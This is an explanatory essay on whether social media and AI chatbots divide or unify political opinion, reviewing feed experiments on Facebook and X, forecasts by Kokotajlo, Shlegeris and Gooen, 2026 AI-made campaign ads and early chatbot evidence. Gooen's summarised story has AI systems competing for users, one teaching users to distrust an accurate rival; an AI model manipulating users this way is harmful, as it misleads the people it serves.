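Before social media, some researchers expected the internet to divide the public into separate audiences. In *Electronic Communities*, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1996) argued that better search and wider access could connect distant people, but could also lead people to spend more time on special interests and screen out everyone else. They called the second outcome cyberbalkanisation.

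Their later paper, *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?* (2005), shows mathematically when this would happen. It describes each person by a knowledge profile, a list of how much they know about each topic, and compares two profiles by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same mix of topics and 0 means none in common. Suppose two neighbours each read three articles a week. Two are about their town, because the local paper prints little else, and the third is about chess for one and astronomy for the other. Their profiles for town, chess and astronomy are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), so the cosine is 0.8. If the internet then offers more articles on chess and astronomy than either has time to read, and each reads three about their own hobby, the cosine falls to 0.

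The split therefore happens only if people can reach more than they have time to read and use that choice to specialise. Someone who likes variety could use the same technology to read more widely, so the forecast was conditional.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more worried. In *Republic.com* (2001) he imagined a personalised newspaper, the "Daily Me", with only what its reader had asked for. Readers would stop coming across views they had not looked for and would have fewer experiences in common. He also argued that like-minded people who talk mainly to each other tend to become more extreme, so he expected many separate groups to drift apart and find it harder to understand one another.

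Eli Pariser, an internet activist, thought software would choose what people saw. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011) he described two friends who searched Google for "BP" in 2010, during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One got news of the spill and the other got investment information. Pariser predicted that each person would end up alone in a bubble they had not chosen and could not see, so even two supporters of the same party might share few facts. All three forecasts pointed towards many small audiences, but the United States was moving towards two large hostile camps.

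### What people saw in their feeds

Most Facebook feeds favoured the user's own political side but still included posts from the other. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) draws on Facebook's records for all active adult users in the United States in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4 per cent of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, 14.7 per cent from the other side, and the rest from sources with no clear leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from their own side. Political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw, and news only 6.7 per cent.

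Feeds on X (formerly Twitter) were more one-sided, but mainly because of whom people chose to follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recorded what American users saw in 2023 in the chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow, and in the algorithmic feed, which adds and reorders posts. Conservative posts made up 5.4 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3 per cent in their algorithmic ones. For Republicans and independents together, the figures were 52.4 and 54.2 per cent. The algorithm slightly reduced the separation between the two groups. With political posts divided into conservative and other, the overlap was 0.53 in the chronological feed and 0.55 in the algorithmic one.

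Later research suggests that X's algorithm often does the opposite of what Pariser feared, at least for people on the left. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that the algorithmic feed showed left-leaning users over 22 per cent more right-leaning content and 80 per cent more toxic content than the chronological feed did. But it showed right-leaning users 17 per cent less left-leaning content, which is closer to a filter bubble. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reports on a study of 715 American users that also found a stronger effect among Democrats. According to Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026), the same study suggests that users cause this by arguing with posts they dislike. Angry replies count as engagement, so the algorithm shows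 users more of the posts that provoke them.

### Leaving the platform or changing its feed

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid some of them to stay off the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who stayed off knew less about the news afterwards, and their views on policy were less polarised. Their dislike of the other party did not fall significantly.

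A much larger experiment in 2020, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024), studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27 per cent of them to leave the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election and the rest to leave for only one week. Leaving had close to zero effect on policy polarisation or hostility, and the estimates were precise. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump, but that result did not pass the test the researchers had set in advance.

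This experiment was part of a project by academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. In another part, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random half of more than 20,000 users on each platform a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources. Their policy views and their feelings about the other party did not change measurably.

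Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo-chamber idea on 23,377 Facebook users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of half of them, which cut the share of such posts from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, and the share from sources with no clear leaning rose by more. None of eight attitude measures, including hostility, extremity and belief in false claims, changed significantly, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Users also partly offset the change by becoming more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

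Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected to the chronological-feed study in *Science* in 2024, pointing out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in its standard feed. The study therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual, and it might have found a difference in another year.

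### Switching the algorithm on

Nearly all of these participants had been on the platforms for years, and most were accustomed to ranked feeds. Gauthier and colleagues could test the first effects of an algorithm on some people because X let users choose their feed, and about a quarter had chosen the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks.

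Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right. Among the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those who switched came to regard the criminal investigations of Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who did not switch. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and had a less favourable view of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions, although that comparison had three times as many participants. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties.

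The results probably differed because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Those who switched it on began following conservative activists, and by the end their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning an algorithm off does not undo those follows, so the Meta studies could have found no effect even if Meta's algorithm had affected users years earlier.

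That explanation is plausible but unproven. People who seek out a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and might respond differently to the same posts. The shift was also in one direction, so it would have increased polarisation between the parties only if it mainly affected people already on the right. It appeared to, but the sample was too small to be sure.

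### Showing people the other side

If like-minded feeds cause polarisation, exposure to opposing views should reduce it. Christopher Bail and colleagues tested this in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). They recruited about 1,650 American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly and paid some of them to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, though *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes that this change was not statistically significant.

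In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets with opposing views. The results were more encouraging: about two months later, users disliked the other party slightly less, though their political opinions had not changed. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that Levy used news outlets, whereas Bail used opinion leaders. A politician's attack on the reader's party may provoke readers more than an opposing newspaper's report. Bail also measured policy views, while Levy's effect was on hostility, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

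### Removing hostile posts

Later experiments changed the tone of the feed as well as its political balance. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The 1,256 participants used X as normal for three days. For the next seven days, the extension pushed flagged posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

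People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 points warmer on the 100-point thermometer than their control group, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 points colder. Both results are only just statistically significant. The experiment included only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, so the effect on an average user is probably smaller. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States, but they measured the effect the day after the experiment ended and do not show that it lasted.

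A longer and larger test has since found a similar effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tried five methods, including promoting compassionate or curious posts, demoting insults and outrage, and adding news from 95 credible outlets. Taken together, the five methods narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other by 1.5 points, about a twentieth of the 29 points by which that gap grew in the United States from 1978 to 2020.

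The result could still be partly due to luck. Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes, and if those were unrelated and the new feeds had no effect, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one passing the 5 per cent test. But three of the ten passed, and all five methods moved hostility in the same direction. People became a little less hostile, but there was no clear effect on their empathy for the other side or their knowledge of the news.

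| Experiment | What changed | Length | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott, 2018 | Left Facebook | 4 weeks | No clear change |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Left Facebook or Instagram | 6 weeks | None |
| Guess, 2020 | Chronological feed, Meta | 3 months | None |
| Nyhan and colleagues, 2020 | A third fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | None |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | None |
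| Levy | Added opposing news outlets | 2 months | Gap down 1.0 point |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | Fewer hostile posts on X | 1 week | Other party 2.1 points warmer |
| Stray and colleagues, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap down 1.5 points |

### Why the results differ

Hostility changed when researchers added or removed posts based on their content or outlet, but not when they only altered the general rule for ordering posts, reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources or took people off the platform. This makes sense if feeds were already mixed. If half of a person's feed comes from like-minded sources and only 7 per cent of it is political, they will not notice much political difference when the like-minded share falls to a third. Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts is a much larger change.

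But it is unclear why switching on X's algorithm didn't increase hostility in Gauthier's experiment. The algorithm promotes hostile posts, and Piccardi and colleagues made people colder by raising exposure to such posts by only 23 per cent. Perhaps the effect is brief, and people get used to the extra hostile posts within seven weeks. X's algorithm may also have changed between 2023 and 2024.

It also matters whether people leave a platform or only see a different feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that leaving has political effects because it cuts people off from the accounts they follow, while changing the feed does not. The 2018 experiment supports this, but the much larger one in 2020 mostly does not. The 2020 experiment may have missed some effect because its comparison group also left for a week and news of a presidential election was hard to avoid anywhere. Its result still deserves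 more weight.

None of these experiments can measure a platform's effect on a whole society, just as comparing German districts could not show the national effect of austerity. If Facebook had made every politician in America ruder, people who left it would still have encountered those politicians elsewhere, so there would have been no difference between those who left and those who stayed.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected angrier and more partisan posts than users said they wanted. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn from such ranking what to post, which gradually changes what everyone can read. Stray and colleagues likewise expect a new algorithm to do more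 good if a platform adopts it for all users, because journalists and politicians would adapt to it.

This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify dismissing every null result. If social media were the main cause of polarisation, it would be hard to explain why older Americans polarised faster than younger ones up to 2016, or why hostility did not rise in Britain and Germany, where people used the same platforms.

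### How wider contact could align conflicts

In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), the sociologist Petter Törnberg proposed a different way social media could polarise whole societies. In his model, contact between people makes them more alike, but more contact can still divide a country, depending on whether the people they meet live nearby.

Two invented towns, each split evenly between parties A and B, illustrate the reasoning. Everyone in the fishing town opposes limits on catches, and everyone in the inland town supports them. Nationally, each party is therefore half for and half against, and the overlap between the parties on this issue is 1. If people then start talking to supporters of their own party across the country and adopt the majority view they find there, A's supporters might settle on opposing limits and B's on supporting them.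 The overlap would fall to 0. The country would still be evenly split on limits, but by party instead of by town.

When this happens to many issues, tastes and habits at once, the result is partisan sorting. People who interact only locally keep a mix of disagreements that cut across party lines. The University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022) gives the example of a Republican from Mississippi who may have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Republican from Texas. Contact with people elsewhere weakens those regional ties and leaves party as the main thing people share.

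Törnberg's model explains how social media could produce two camps without echo chambers, instead of the many small audiences that Sunstein and Pariser expected. It also shows why more contact between people might not help. Bail's experiment, which is sometimes cited in support of the model, is doubtful evidence for it because the Republicans in the experiment moved away from the people they heard from, while people in the model move closer to them.

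The model is a computer simulation, so it shows only that the mechanism could work. American sorting was well under way before most people had internet access, and cable television and national newspapers also encourage people to align with their party nationwide. The age pattern also counts against online contact as the main cause. Social media may have continued a process that older media began.

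### What the forecasts got wrong

People did choose like-minded company online, as Sunstein expected, but the forecasts relied too much on the idea that separation leads to ignorance of the other side, which then leads to hostility. On X, users often see the other side at its most irritating. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's forecast has held up best because they said the outcome depended on whether people use greater choice to narrow what they read, which researchers could check.

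Social media also kept changing. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and its rules changed after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. A prediction about social media made in 2011 was about products that did not exist yet. The same will apply to forecasts about chatbots, including the claim that, unlike social media, they bring people's views together.

Gauthier's results suggest that experiments on a medium are most informative when people first start using it, because its early effects can persist after researchers switch it off. The large Facebook experiments came much too late for that. By the second half of 2020, the platform had 231 million monthly users in the United States and could already have influenced the views of nearly all adults there, directly or through other people.

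## 2020–2026: forecasts that AI would divide the internet, and how they fared

In November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that AI would leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies. Others have since predicted nearly the opposite, that the public will split into many communities, each relying on its own AI. These forecasts are arguments and stories with little data behind them, but Kokotajlo's next one was about 2026, so it can be checked.

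### Fewer and stronger ideologies

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, labelled the argument speculation. It starts from software that helps people change other people's minds, such as a chatbot retrained to promote a cause, or a "coach" that reads a conversation and suggests what to say next. Kokotajlo argued that these tools would get much faster feedback than earlier propagandists did, because they could learn constantly from millions of conversations instead of relying on slow and unreliable signs of success. The argument then has four steps:

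1. Supporters of an ideology use the tools on fellow believers, to keep them loyal, and on outsiders, to win them over.
2. Some groups have better tools than others. If all the tools were equally good, the balance between ideologies might not change.
3. Large groups have more money and data for building tools, and the tools improve with use, so large groups gain the most.
4. The number of ideologies falls. Those that remain have fewer internal splits, because whoever controls the tools can impose a standard version.

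The conclusion depends mostly on the third step. Suppose three ideologies have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the public, and in each round an ideology multiplies its following by a factor proportional to its share, so larger ones grow faster. After one round, their shares are about 66, 24 and 11 per cent, and the effective number of ideologies has fallen from 2.6 to 2.0. If all three had equally good tools, it would have stayed at 2.6.

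Kokotajlo mentioned suggestions that the printing press had helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio had helped the totalitarian movements of the twentieth century. Neither example supports the argument well. Printing was followed by more churches, not fewer. German radio slightly hindered the Nazis until they controlled the government, so its effect depended on who owned the transmitters. Kokotajlo's post, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also published, predicts only gradual progress in persuasion, along with improving defences and a moderate decline in society's ability to reason together.

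One reader replied that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became harder to leave, in which case debate would still suffer and the camps would share fewer trusted sources. Kokotajlo called this a good point and said that perhaps he had been wrong to emphasise the number. In the same discussion, he predicted that many people would use persuasion tools on themselves to become more faithful to what they already believed.

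The reader's version is more plausible because it does not require any group to get ahead of the others. It would show up only in measures of how much groups overlap and understand each other, not in a count of parties or ideologies. But loyalty to a camp isn't always harmful, since it helped Germany's Catholics and socialists resist the Nazis.

### Four territories

In August 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. In the story, social networks, news sites and even email programs routinely hide some ideas and promote others. The most advanced ones measure how their audience reacts and use the results to choose what to show next. The internet has split into four territories. The Western left controls one, the Western right controls another with less advanced technology, the Chinese Communist Party controls the third, and Vladimir Putin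 controls the fourth. Most people stay in one territory and adopt the opinions it promotes.

Kokotajlo expected "a few really big" bubbles instead of many small ones, partly because large ideologies grow more easily, and partly because the models used for censorship and persuasion are expensive and require rare expertise. A small company therefore finds it easier to use Google's models and accept their political slant. In the story, a coalition of Christians does build its own social network, email program and payment system, but it is short of money and engineers, so its software is buggy and its propaganda is years out of date.

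A reader doubted that the internet could divide so quickly. Kokotajlo answered that right-wing media and social networks were already forming an alternate universe, but conceded that predicting a complete set of right-wing services by about 2024 was probably too bold. The same reader asked whether AI could also detect propaganda and protect people from it. Kokotajlo replied that propaganda usually doesn't make claims that both sides could verify as false, and works mainly by selecting and presenting facts. Each faction would therefore train a filter to remove the other factions' propaganda. If that happened, the camps would stop seeing one another's evidence and opinions, and would largely stop understanding one another.

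### Many sealed communities

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a 2025 essay that AI could let small communities shut out the rest of society. They struggle to do this now because talented writers and producers are scarce. A strict church can offer its teenagers Christian novels and Christian rock, but most competing entertainment is better made. AI could write the church ten thousand novels as gripping as any bestseller, provide a tutor that teaches advanced calculus but never mentions evolution, and read every message the children send.

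Isolation would also be less of a financial disadvantage. Children from closed communities often earn less as adults because they lack the qualifications and contacts employers want, but this wouldn't matter if nobody needed to work. Parents would also have better reasons to keep their children away from the outside world, which would become more frightening as AI made advertising, entertainment and even flirtation more manipulative.

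Shlegeris also rejects the hope that a truthful AI would persuade people to leave such communities. If an AI told devout believers that their faith was unfounded, they would stop using that AI, perhaps switching to an equally good competitor that agreed with them.

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting and reasoning tools, wrote a short story that begins in 2028. Trump supporters use one AI for their reasoning, the far left uses another, people in the middle use a third, and two consulting firms sell their own. The most accurate AI is slow, expensive and unpopular, and the Trump supporters' AI is particularly good at making users distrust the accurate one. The AIs then compete for uncommitted people, because money spent on them has much more effect than money spent on believers. Eventually most people are locked in to one AI, and each group lets its AI trade with the others for it.

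That ending resembles the Netherlands of the 1930s, where separate publics left the bargaining to their leaders. The Dutch arrangement depended on every camp being a minority that needed partners, and Gooen does not say whether the groups in the story are too. Gooen calls the story speculative fiction, and Shlegeris assumes AI far more capable than today's, so events up to 2026 can't confirm or refute either.

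### Fixed costs and cheap content

The forecasts disagree largely because they focus on different costs. Developing a leading model is expensive, and the cost is the same however many people use it, which favours a few large suppliers. Generating one more article or answer costs very little, so each supplier can serve many different audiences.

If a model costs F a year to develop and c a year to run for each user, the average annual cost per user is F/n + c, where n is the number of users. If F is $1 billion and the model has 100 million users, development costs $10 per user. The Dutch orthodox Protestant broadcaster had 126,000 members in 1939, and a group of that size would have to pay almost $8,000 per member. On these figures, a leading AI model would be too expensive for each Dutch pillar to have its own, although each could afford its own radio broadcaster.

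The group could instead instruct or retrain someone else's model. Companies including Meta and DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download and modify. If adapting one costs $1 million a year, those 126,000 members would pay about $8 each. The cost of getting a model with the group's politics therefore depends largely on whether a model's political outlook is fixed during its expensive development or is easy to change afterwards. Kokotajlo assumes in his 2021 story that the outlook comes with the model, while Shlegeris assumes that a community can get whatever outlook it wants.

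Quality also affects which models people use. In October 2023 Kokotajlo wrote that a handful of companies would control the best models, and that most people would use those models most of the time, even if smaller ones suited their tastes better. He was discussing whether chatbots would talk freely about subjects such as their own feelings, but the reasoning applies equally to politics. Committed believers may be satisfied with a model that is adapted to their views but a year behind the best, while everyone else may still choose a better one.

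High fixed costs also give a company a reason to avoid taking sides, which the 2021 story left out. A company that has spent billions on a model needs as many customers as possible, so it can't easily risk offending half the country. The three American television networks were in the same position in the 1960s. An owner with political aims may accept losing some customers, but the economics favour a few suppliers with broad appeal over a few partisan ones. Even a single supplier could divide its audience, though, by giving different users different answers.

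### What had happened by 2026

Most of Kokotajlo's 2021 story proved accurate, including its account of chatbots, AI agents and the scale of investment. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, counted the expected rise in AI propaganda among the story's few failures. Asked about that prediction in Collier's (2026) *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said, "I think I basically missed this," and added that AI propaganda had appeared but on a smaller scale than he had feared.

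The separate technology did not appear either. Elon Musk bought Twitter, later renamed X, rather than the right building its own internet. Many left-wing users stayed, and Kokotajlo said he would have claimed success only if the split between X and its rival Bluesky had gone much further. China and Russia controlled their own parts of the internet, but more by law than by AI. China had blocked Facebook and Twitter since 2009, and Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, a few weeks after it invaded Ukraine.

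Kokotajlo attributes the mistake mainly to politics. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be openly left-wing and to use their moderation rules to influence debate. He assumed that they would keep doing so with better AI and that their opponents would leave and build their own services. But that kind of moderation fell out of favour. Some companies moved towards Donald Trump and others became more explicitly neutral, so the right had less reason to leave.

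His earlier explanation was that governments, companies and campaigns had been slower to misuse AI than he had feared. In the interview he said that this might not be true and that he was confused about it. He also said that a company trying to influence its users competently would avoid obvious propaganda and tilt its chatbot only very slightly, which outsiders would struggle to detect. He doubts that any company is doing this, because nobody has exposed such a project, companies seem to be hedging between the parties, and training a model this way would require measuring whether each user's views had changed.

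Collier was more sceptical, arguing that AI had changed the information environment much less than many people had predicted. Kokotajlo said he had "huge error bars" on the effect. It might be negligible, or as large as he had predicted but unnoticed, because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results.

That uncertainty is reasonable for hidden influence, but the prediction of four territories was still wrong. Separate social networks, payment systems and email programs would be easy to see, and most people on the Western left and right still use the same ones. The prediction failed mainly because it misjudged what companies and their owners would choose to do, which is harder to extrapolate than the technology and could change again.

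### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to a total from the journalism institute Poynter (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). This was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections. Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90 per cent of the ads.

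The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that monitors political advertising, published counts during the campaign. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* gives the figures for May, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives those for September. For October, the number of ads and the spending come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), and the share without a disclaimer comes from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

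| 2026 count | AI-made ads found | Spending | Share from Republican or conservative sponsors | Share with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | 52% |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| October | 220 | At least $137 million | Not given | Over 70% |

The growth is real, but the comparison with 2024 exaggerates it. If $187 million is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, campaigns spent less than about $62,000 on AI-made ads that year, a total so low that researchers probably missed many ads. The recent counts are also too low, because the Wesleyan Media Project finds ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's checks for AI imagery, and so misses any that look ordinary. No federal rule requires a label, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute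 the many unlabeled ads to a patchwork of state laws.

Even so, AI-made ads were a small part of the campaign. Winslow, in *Study*, reports a forecast of $11.6 billion for all political advertising in the 2026 elections, and the $187 million spent on AI-made ads is about 1.6 per cent of that. The $187 million mostly paid for showing the ads rather than making them, so it can't be used to measure how much AI reduced the cost of producing propaganda.

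These ads are only weak evidence about the 2021 forecast. Kokotajlo described systems that study each audience's reactions and adjust what that audience sees, and a campaign could use AI this way without putting AI imagery in its ads. A television commercial also reaches supporters of both parties. The Republican share fits the second step of the 2020 argument, that some groups will have better tools than others or use them sooner. But a count of ads does not show whether they changed any votes, and Democrats could quickly copy a technique that worked.

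### When a divided public is useful

Kokotajlo assumed that people would use persuasion tools to win converts. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a governing elite might prefer to keep the public divided. In the model, the elite can adopt one of two policies only if a majority supports it, but it can choose either if the public is evenly split. The policy it prefers may change from one period to the next as circumstances change. The elite can shift public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

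Suppose the elite gains 1 each time it gets the policy it wants. Shifting the share of the public that supports a policy by x costs 25x², so a shift of 10 percentage points costs 0.25 and one of 20 points costs 1. The elite now wants a policy that 60 per cent of people support, but there is an even chance that it will want the alternative next time. If it does nothing now, it may need a 10-point shift later, at an expected cost of 0.125. Reducing support to about 57 per cent now would lower the total expected cost to about 0.08, so the elite gains by weakening a majority that agrees with it.

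In the model, an evenly divided public lets a single elite change the majority with a small push if it later needs to. Over many periods, the elite never moves opinion away from an even split and often moves it closer. Cheaper persuasion lets it move opinion toward an even split faster and from a wider range of starting points.

Kunievsky then adds a rival elite that always wants the opposite policy and takes power in the next period. The first elite may instead want a majority so large that the rival will not find it worth overturning. The table applies the model's formulas to three costs of persuasion over two periods, assuming that an elite is equally likely to want either policy next and that future gains count as much as present ones. In each case, the majority initially supports what the first elite wants.

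| Cost of a 10-point shift | One elite, starting from an 80% majority | Two rivals, starting from a 60% majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Leaves it at 80% | Leaves it at 60%, which is already safe |
| 0.25 | Leaves it at 80% | Raises it to 70% to make it safe |
| 0.05 | Reduces it to 70% | Leaves it at 60%, which the rival can overturn |

When there are rivals, cheaper persuasion at first leads to a larger majority, but eventually a majority is no longer worth building. In the last row, only a majority of about 95 per cent would be safe, and creating it would cost more than it was worth. In Kunievsky's simulations of many periods, high costs can preserve broad agreement, but low costs lead to an even split. In the model, rivalry can therefore reduce polarisation, but only until persuasion becomes cheap enough.

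The model's definition of polarisation is narrow, as Kunievsky acknowledges. A public that divides evenly on one question counts as maximally polarised, even if the question cuts across both parties and nobody dislikes anyone. The result is therefore not a forecast of two hostile camps. If division produced hostility, it might undermine the elite's strategy, because people who dislike the other side are harder to win over, and a little persuasion would no longer change the majority.

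The model also predicts that an elite will put less effort into dividing the public when the policy it wants is unlikely to change. A movement with a fixed creed, like those in Kokotajlo's forecasts, has little use for followers who change sides easily. Once the Nazis controlled German radio, for example, they used it to seek near-unanimous support. The insurance argument better fits a pragmatic government, such as one that expects to raise trade barriers one year and remove them another.

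## 2024–2026: evidence that chatbots pull people towards common views

The forecasts that AI would divide the public assumed that people would get much of their political information from it. Surveys differ widely on how many Americans use chatbots for political information. In October 2026, 8 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). The share who used chatbots or similar models to inform themselves about politics was 47 per cent in Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025) and about 44 per cent in its *Views on AI in elections* (2026).

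Much of the difference comes from the questions. Pew asked about current use for one set of elections, while Verasight counted anyone who had ever asked about politics. In the 2025 survey, 14 per cent asked less than once a month and only 24 per cent at least weekly. Even so, Verasight's totals look too high. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of adults used chatbots for anything at all and 13 per cent used them for news. If that is right, Verasight's totals can be correct only if nearly every chatbot user asks about politics at some point.

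People's stated intentions are an even worse guide to actual use. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), published in June, 44 per cent of adults said they were likely to fact-check a candidate with a chatbot, and 33 per cent said they were likely to ask which candidate best matched their views. In Pew's October survey, 8 per cent of adults used chatbots for election information. Of these, 71 per cent used them to check claims and 40 per cent wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate, or about 6 and 3 per cent of all adults, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

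Eleven per cent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, against 4 per cent of those aged 50 and over, so the older Americans who had polarised fastest up to 2016 were among the least likely to use them this way. Many more adults, six in ten, read AI-written text without opening a chatbot, in the summaries that search engines place above their results.

Records of real conversations also suggest that people use chatbots for politics only a small part of the time. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified users' messages in 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9 per cent, using a definition broad enough to include a complaint to a government agency. People asked for information, drafted letters and worked through documents far more often than they stated an opinion. For example, someone who wants help appealing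 against a benefits decision may never see an argument about welfare.

This changed after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner on 6 November 2024. American users did not talk about politics with chatbots much more than before, but when they did, they stated more opinions, used more emotional language and took more extreme positions. Users in other countries showed no such change, so the election result was probably the cause. The conversations come from people who agreed to release them, tried out a site for comparing models or shared links publicly, so these users are not a cross-section of the public.

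### The argument for convergence

Even light use could bring people's views closer if everyone got much the same answers. A few companies supply most of the chatbots that Americans use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 per cent of adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Google's Gemini, while about one in ten or fewer used Grok or Claude. The companies train their models on similar text. They also have a commercial reason to make the answers accurate, because customers use the same models for work on contracts, medicine and computer code, and will leave if the answers are wrong.

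In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* made this argument by comparing chatbots with earlier media. He argued that the printing press and TikTok amplified radical voices because they let more people publish, while radio and television favoured elites and experts because they were expensive to run. He expected chatbots to resemble radio and television. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes the passage and traces his word for this effect, "technocratising", to an essay by Dan Williams from earlier that month.

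The history of radio only partly supports this. A medium with few suppliers gives many people the same message, but the message depends on who controls those suppliers, as the Nazi takeover of German radio showed.

Similar training data also does not guarantee similar politics. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 31 models vote on bills before Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 survey questions, and placed them on the same scales as legislators, judges and voters. On the main division between the parties in Congress, the models fell in the middle on average. But their overall positions varied widely, and a single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on abortion, for example, and to the right of committed Republicans on policing. Such a model looks moderate only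 because its extreme positions cancel out. However, the models had to give one-word answers while pretending to be voters or politicians, whereas real users usually get several paragraphs with qualifications.

The commercial argument is stronger for facts that customers can check than for politics, because a programmer soon notices when code doesn't work, but a voter may never find out that a chatbot misdescribed a candidate's tax plan. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

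### Simulated users and a 20 per cent assumption

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested the argument using tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society. All the chatbots moved people away from the extremes. Grok pulled them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left with about equal strength. Hardline partisans on both sides moved towards the centre on average, even when the chatbot knew their politics.

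The users in these conversations were AI models, not real people, as James Rosen-Birch explained in UnHerd (2026). Half had instructions to hold particular views taken from survey data. The users discussed political subjects with each chatbot, and Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the user's original position (80 per cent) and the chatbot's answer (20 per cent).

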